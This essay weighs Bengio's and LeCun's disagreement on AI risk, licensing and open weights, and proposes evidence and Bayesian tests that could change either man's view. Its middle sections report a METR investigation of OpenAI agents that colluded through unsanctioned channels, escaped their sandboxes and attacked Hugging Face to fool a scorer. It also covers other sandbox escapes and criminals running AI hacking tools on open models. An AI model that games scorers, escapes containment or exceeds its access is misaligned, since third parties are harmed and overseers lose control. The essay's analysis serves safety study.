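No newer survey of this size seems to have replaced the 2023 one. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its human baseline. The study put the same question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. Developers train these models on much of the same writing, so the models' agreement is a poor substitute for surveying the researchers again.

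### Does the employer predict the view?

If interests explain the disagreement, experts who work for companies should be less worried about AI, or at least about companies, than those who don't. The best evidence is a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, carried out between August and October 2024. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

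The 21-point gap is substantial, but selection could explain it, since people who distrust AI companies may avoid working for them. On the question nearest to Bengio's licence, whether the government can regulate AI effectively, experts at universities and at companies had similar views, and 53% of all the experts had little or no confidence. Yet more of them feared that the government would regulate too little than too much. Many experts apparently want the government to regulate AI even though they doubt it will do so well.

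Field's results by employer are no clearer. Industry staff were a little more likely than academics to think that others overstate catastrophic risk, but less likely to think that people can always turn AI off or that safety work wastes time. Only 14 industry staff seem to have taken part, so chance could easily explain these differences.

No published survey appears to compare experts' views on open weights by employer or funder. McClain and colleagues had too few experts from non-profit organisations to report them separately, so their results don't show whether people in jobs like Bengio's at LawZero differ from other experts. Researchers could ask the same experts about loss of control, misuse, trust in government, open weights and who pays them, then check whether employers still predict views on openness among those with the same technical beliefs.

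## What evidence would change either man's mind

Another way to find out why someone supports a policy is to watch how he reacts to new evidence. If Bengio and LeCun disagree because they hold different beliefs about whether people can control AI, evidence that people can't should weaken LeCun's opposition to restrictions, and evidence that they can should soften Bengio's demand for licensing.

### What each man has said would move him

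Bengio began his 2023 FAQ by writing that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". A sound argument that the danger is far off would reassure him. He agrees that people will have time to prepare if superhuman AI takes many more decades, and he hopes it does. A demonstrated method of control would also reassure him, since the only systems he would restrict access to are superhuman ones that nobody has shown to be safe. He expects safe ones to help defend people against rogue AI. But in the same FAQ he compares superhuman AI to guns and nuclear technology, which not everyone should own, so a proof of control might not be enough to make him accept open weights.

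LeCun's conditions are harder to find. Digital Trends reports that in 2023 he told the BBC that a highly advanced AI would run in a data centre "with an off switch", and that people who realise a system isn't safe just won't build it. This seems to be the closest he has come to saying when he would hold a system back. He did not say what would count as unsafe, or whether the builder's own judgement is enough. An objector in Bengio's FAQ makes the same argument in nearly the same words. Bengio replies that builders can be greedy or mistaken, and that in 1945 physicists tested the first atomic bomb despite some uncertainty about whether it would ignite the atmosphere.

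The off switch is also a poor argument for open weights, because nobody can switch off the copies that strangers have downloaded.

LeCun did not tell Manyika what finding would justify a higher bar for publishing research, but his other remarks give a few more clues. He told Time that it would have been stupid to put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. By that standard, an AI system that kept failing well-designed tests should worry him. In Seoul, according to Park, he dismissed the idea of an AI takeover partly because current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, so a much cleverer system ought at least to make him reconsider.

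### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into practice targets, and it had unknowingly given some of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

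LeCun blames the "sandboxes", the sealed-off environments where OpenAI ran the agents. He told Forlini that they were "leaky and horribly designed" and that such incidents are "totally preventable". METR's account partly supports him, because the agents communicated through a shared service that was never designed to keep its users apart. But OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to examine how well the safeguards worked, so METR could not say how easily better engineering would have prevented the attack.

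METR's findings are harder to reconcile with LeCun's claim that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, because agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. LeCun may mean only that they were trying to score well, as they had been trained to do. That is a fair description, but it also fits Bengio's warning about agents that pursue a goal and ignore the limits their operators set.

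Bengio told the Security Council that "uncontrolled AI agents" had launched coordinated cyberattacks. The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions, but loss of control also means that the operator can't stop the system, which is less clear here. The activity died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July, so OpenAI was at least very slow to regain control.

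The agents that started cheating were usually the ones with impossible tasks, as the loophole argument predicts. LeCun can point to another finding in the report, a blunder of the sort he expects from language models. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI never built that check. They could have cheated successfully within hours, but hundreds of them attacked another company to get round the check.

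However, the attack counts against LeCun's belief that language models plan badly. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. LeCun could reply that they planned in text and code, not in the physical world, but that kind of planning is enough for a cyberattack.

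METR's report has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and let OpenAI remove confidential details, though they say they note any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

### Why both men can stand firm

Bengio and LeCun could accept every fact in METR's report and still disagree about what it proves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why:

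new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ probability if it is false)

The belief here is that even careful developers cannot reliably control today's agents, and the alternative is that they could, but the laboratories are careless. Suppose an event like the July break-in has a probability of 0.9 if the belief is true and 0.6 if the alternative is. The break-in then multiplies the odds of the belief by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. If two people both reason correctly, one who began with odds of 1:1 now has odds of 1.5:1, a probability of 60%, while one who began at 1:1,000 has odds of 1.5:1,000, still only about 0.15%.

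The break-in is weak evidence that agents are uncontrollable, because careless laboratories would probably have caused something like it even if agents were controllable. A breakout from an environment that independent engineers had tested and certified would be much more informative. If such a breakout has a probability of 0.5 when agents are uncontrollable and 0.01 when they are not, observing one multiplies the odds that they are uncontrollable by 50.

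| Evidence | Probability if agents are uncontrollable | Probability if laboratories are merely careless | Someone who began at 1:1 | Someone who began at 1:1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A break-in like July's | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.15% |
| No such break-in | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% | 0.025% |
| A breakout from a certified environment | 0.5 | 0.01 | 98% | About 5% |

These figures are invented, but they show what would have to happen for a sceptic to take notice. The 5% in the last row is the chance that agents are uncontrollable, not the chance of catastrophe. If uncontrollable agents led to catastrophe one time in five, the risk would be about 1%, which was the break-even point for the restriction in the earlier example.

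The "No such break-in" row applies to Bengio. On these figures, a summer without a break-in would have lowered an estimate of 50% to 20%, a bigger change than the break-in caused. Anyone who counts the July break-in as evidence of danger should therefore be willing to count a few years without such incidents as evidence of safety, provided companies report incidents honestly.

There have been other incidents besides the one in July. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a milder case in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German message board when they were supposed to be retrieving information from the web. If each incident independently multiplied the odds by 1.5, 17 incidents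 would move a sceptic from odds of 1:1,000 to roughly even odds.

But the incidents aren't independent. LeCun thinks many laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, so after the first breakout he would expect plenty of others, and each new one would be weaker evidence to him. To change his mind, researchers would have to sort the incidents by how well the environments were built. If agents escape from the best-built environments about as often as from the worst, carelessness is a poor explanation. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, which could supply the data for this comparison.

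### Good news in January, bad news in July

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his own research had made him much more optimistic over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem, but he was now increasingly confident that people could solve it "in a reasonable number of years". In April he told Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that the change came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work on a safety guarantee for Scientist AI.

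So Bengio does change a technical belief when he gets a new technical result, as he also did in 2023 after ChatGPT appeared. But his policy hardly changed. He recommended licensing in the 2023 FAQ, when he saw no solution, and asked for it again in September 2026, when he was confident that one exists. Although he opened his speech to the Security Council with the July break-in, it can't be the source of his demand for licensing, which he had already made in 2023.

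Bengio's interview with Wiblin helps explain why good news did not soften his policy views. He said the guarantee does not cover misuse, and that a small group using AI to build a lasting dictatorship is now "probably even more likely" than loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. He also said he could not accept even a 1% chance that everyone dies.

Suppose that, of Bengio's 20% risk of catastrophe, 8 percentage points come from loss of control and 12 from people who misuse AI or seize power with it. If Scientist AI removed nine-tenths of the loss-of-control risk, the total would still be 12.8%. Bengio rejects even a 1% risk, so he would not relax his policy at 12.8%. His behaviour is therefore consistent, but it means no technical result about control alone could persuade him to stop supporting a licence requirement.

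The July incident did not contradict his optimism either, because it did not involve his design. He had already told Transformer, an AI news site, before the incident that several of his concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The incident probably changed his sense of how much time was left, because he had hoped to finish a safe design before other systems became too powerful.

LeCun has not visibly changed his mind since the break-in. He said afterwards that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, and later that month he opposed slowing AI development. Given the Bayes figures, it is reasonable for a sceptic not to become much more worried about control after one break-in, but less reasonable to have no concerns. Even on LeCun's own reading, a leading company ran powerful agents in an environment that could not contain them, and a third party suffered as a result.

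### Are criminals using open models?

LeCun's defence of open weights depends on his claim that today's models give criminals little help. At the start of 2026, AI still could not reliably carry out a complete cyberattack without human help, according to TechInformed's account of the International AI Safety Report. This had changed somewhat by November.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations defend themselves against hackers, said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that criminals are taking AI hacking software that security professionals wrote to test defences and running it on "cheap, capable open models" or on closed models they reach through illegal resellers. The NCSC had earlier forecast that, in the period to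 2027, most criminal groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

Some of the NCSC's findings support LeCun. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency said the tools gave typical attackers no capability they would otherwise lack. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. But speed can do harm by itself, because attackers who can try many more targets will find more vulnerable ones, even without new techniques.

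The size of the rise is also uncertain. Only three weeks earlier, British officials had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come, but experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws that AI was uncovering. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, also reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, had repaired more than a thousand in a month.

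The November warning also doesn't show how many attacks depended on open models. Closed models help criminals too. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic analysed 832 accounts to study how attackers use AI. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid monitoring. Counting the criminals caught by companies with closed models therefore can't show which kind of model does more harm.

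The relevant figure for policy is the number of attacks that would not have happened without open models. Suppose AI-assisted attacks rise from 100 to 160 a month, and 30 of the extra 60 use open models. If 20 of those 30 attackers would otherwise have bought access to closed models, withholding the weights would have prevented only 10 attacks. If none could have found a substitute, it would have prevented all 30. Investigators could estimate this figure by checking whether attacks jump after a strong open model appears, and whether attackers give up or switch models when a company closes their accounts.

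For now, the evidence should make LeCun less sure that the dangers are "very widely overstated", at least for cybercrime. It doesn't show that open models could cause a catastrophe, and it has no bearing on biological weapons, Bengio's main example. Bengio should worry less if criminals have had open models as capable as Mythos for a year or two and defenders have still kept the damage from growing.

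### What Scientist AI would have to show

LawZero plans two kinds of experiment, according to Wiblin. In one, researchers will train small versions of Scientist AI from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they will retrain existing open-weight models to behave more like Scientist AI. The retrained models would lack the mathematical guarantee, but they could quickly show whether a model can become more honest without becoming much less capable.

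The results would favour Bengio if Scientist AI were as capable as the ordinary models and its probabilities were accurate, so that events it rated at 10% happened about 10% of the time. He thinks it might be more capable, because a model that understands causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. If it were much less capable, that would count against him, because companies would have little reason to adopt it. Critics doubt that it will arrive in time to matter, because frontier models are advancing fast and LawZero would need billions to train one of its own.

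The guardrail needs a harder test than accuracy on ordinary questions. If it wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 300 such plans has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. With an error rate of 0.01%, the chance is about 3%. LawZero should therefore measure how often the guardrail fails after a capable agent has searched for its mistakes, and whether that rate rises as agents improve.

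Bengio now also wants to build an agent from the same predictor, by using it to estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal safely. This reintroduces the goal and the safety rule from his own loophole argument. One good test would be to give the agent an impossible task, like those OpenAI accidentally set in July. A safe agent would report that it could not do the task honestly, while a dangerous one would look for a dishonest way to do it.

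Success would reduce the danger that Bengio's licensing policy is meant to prevent, but it would also make the policy more workable, since developers would have a method for showing that a system is safe. Failure would bring the policy closer to a ban and should make Bengio less confident that controllable AI is within reach.

### What AMI's planning systems would have to show

In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said he wants AI that is "controllable and safe by design" rather than through fine-tuning. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that AMI Labs was still developing its world models in October 2026. To support his claim, its systems would have to obey their constraints in situations unlike those in their training data, and when the goal is hard to reach.

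LeCun and Manyika discuss how a world model should ignore details it cannot predict and make its predictions within a simplified description of the situation. This is sensible, since a driver doesn't need to track every leaf on the street. But a constraint can protect only what the description includes. If a warehouse robot's world model treats a person's hand as an unpredictable detail and leaves it out, a rule against crushing hands will not work.

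The other feature is curiosity. LeCun said that a system unsure what an action will do should take it, observe the result and correct its model, as babies do when they throw toys off a high chair. That is a good way to learn about toys, but a system in charge of drug doses or a power grid should avoid actions whose effects it can't predict. AMI would have to show that its systems can identify when an experiment is safe.

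The most useful experiment would measure how often a system breaks its constraints, or satisfies only their wording, as its planning improves. LeCun should expect such violations to become rarer, and Bengio should expect them to become more common on hard tasks. AMI could give its planner 1,000 difficult tasks and let it compare ten possible plans for each, then a thousand, then a million. If violations fall from 50 to 5 to none, Bengio has a reason to doubt that his loophole argument applies to this design. If they rise from 5 to 50 to 200, LeCun has a reason to doubt that better planning makes AI safer. Outside judges would have to count the violations, because a plan that exploits a loophole would pass the system's own checks.

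### Tests of values and interests

The simplest way to learn how much risk each man would accept is to ask both what they would do if the chance of catastrophe were 1%. Laboratory results can't show this. Bengio has said that he finds 1% unacceptable. If LeCun agreed, their dispute would be mainly about the facts. If he said he would still oppose every limit on training and release, risk tolerance or his views of power would explain more of the dispute.

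The two men's forecasts about whether a licence would concentrate power would take years to test. A country that introduced a licence could count how many companies, universities and public laboratories were building frontier models five years later, and record whether officials had used the licence to punish critics.

It is easier to test whether interests drive a man's position when he takes a stand that harms his own institution. Suppose a sincere person would do this on half of the occasions that arose, and a person guided by interests on only one in 20. Seeing it happen would multiply the odds that he is sincere by 10. LeCun's departure from Meta was partly a test of this kind, but he had other reasons to leave.

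In a recent example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", and the company paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The pause makes his warning more believable, although a company in the middle of a scandal also benefits from looking careful. Pausing also partly fits LeCun's prediction that people will not build what they realise is unsafe.

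AMI could face a test if it had a valuable model and had to choose between publishing the weights and protecting its sales. LawZero would face one if its experiments went badly, or if a rival's method worked better and deserved the money that Canada and Germany had promised.

| Possible finding | Explanation it tests | Whom it should move, and which way |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break out of an environment that independent engineers certified | Technical belief about control | LeCun, strongly towards limits on training; Bengio is already worried |
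| Capable agents cause no serious incidents for several years, with honest reporting | Technical belief about control | Bengio, towards a weaker licence |
| Competent operators try to switch an AI off and fail | Technical belief about control | LeCun, towards holding such systems back |
| Scientist AI is as capable as ordinary models and its guardrail survives determined search | Technical belief about control | Bengio, towards less fear of losing control, though not of misuse; LeCun, towards accepting that experts can test for safety |
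| AMI's systems break constraints more often as they plan better | Technical belief about control | LeCun, away from his confidence in safety by design |
| AMI's systems break constraints less often as they plan better | Technical belief about control | Bengio, away from the loophole argument, at least for this design |
| Attacks jump after strong open models appear, and few of the attackers could have used closed ones | Technical belief about misuse | LeCun, towards withholding some weights |
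| Criminals have very capable open models for years, and defenders keep the damage from growing | Technical belief about misuse | Bengio, towards more open release, except perhaps where biological weapons are concerned |
| Both men accept a 1% chance of catastrophe and still give opposite advice | Risk tolerance or views of power | Neither man; observers should give values more weight |
| A licence leaves fewer organisations at the frontier, or officials use it against critics | Views of power | Bengio, away from licensing |
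| A licence leaves more organisations at the frontier, and officials apply it fairly | Views of power | LeCun, towards licensing |
| AMI publishes a model it could have sold, or LeCun asks it to withhold one he thinks dangerous at a cost to the company | Institutional interest | Observers, towards trusting LeCun's sincerity |
| LawZero reports that Scientist AI has failed, or Bengio urges its funders to back a rival | Institutional interest | Observers, towards trusting Bengio's sincerity |
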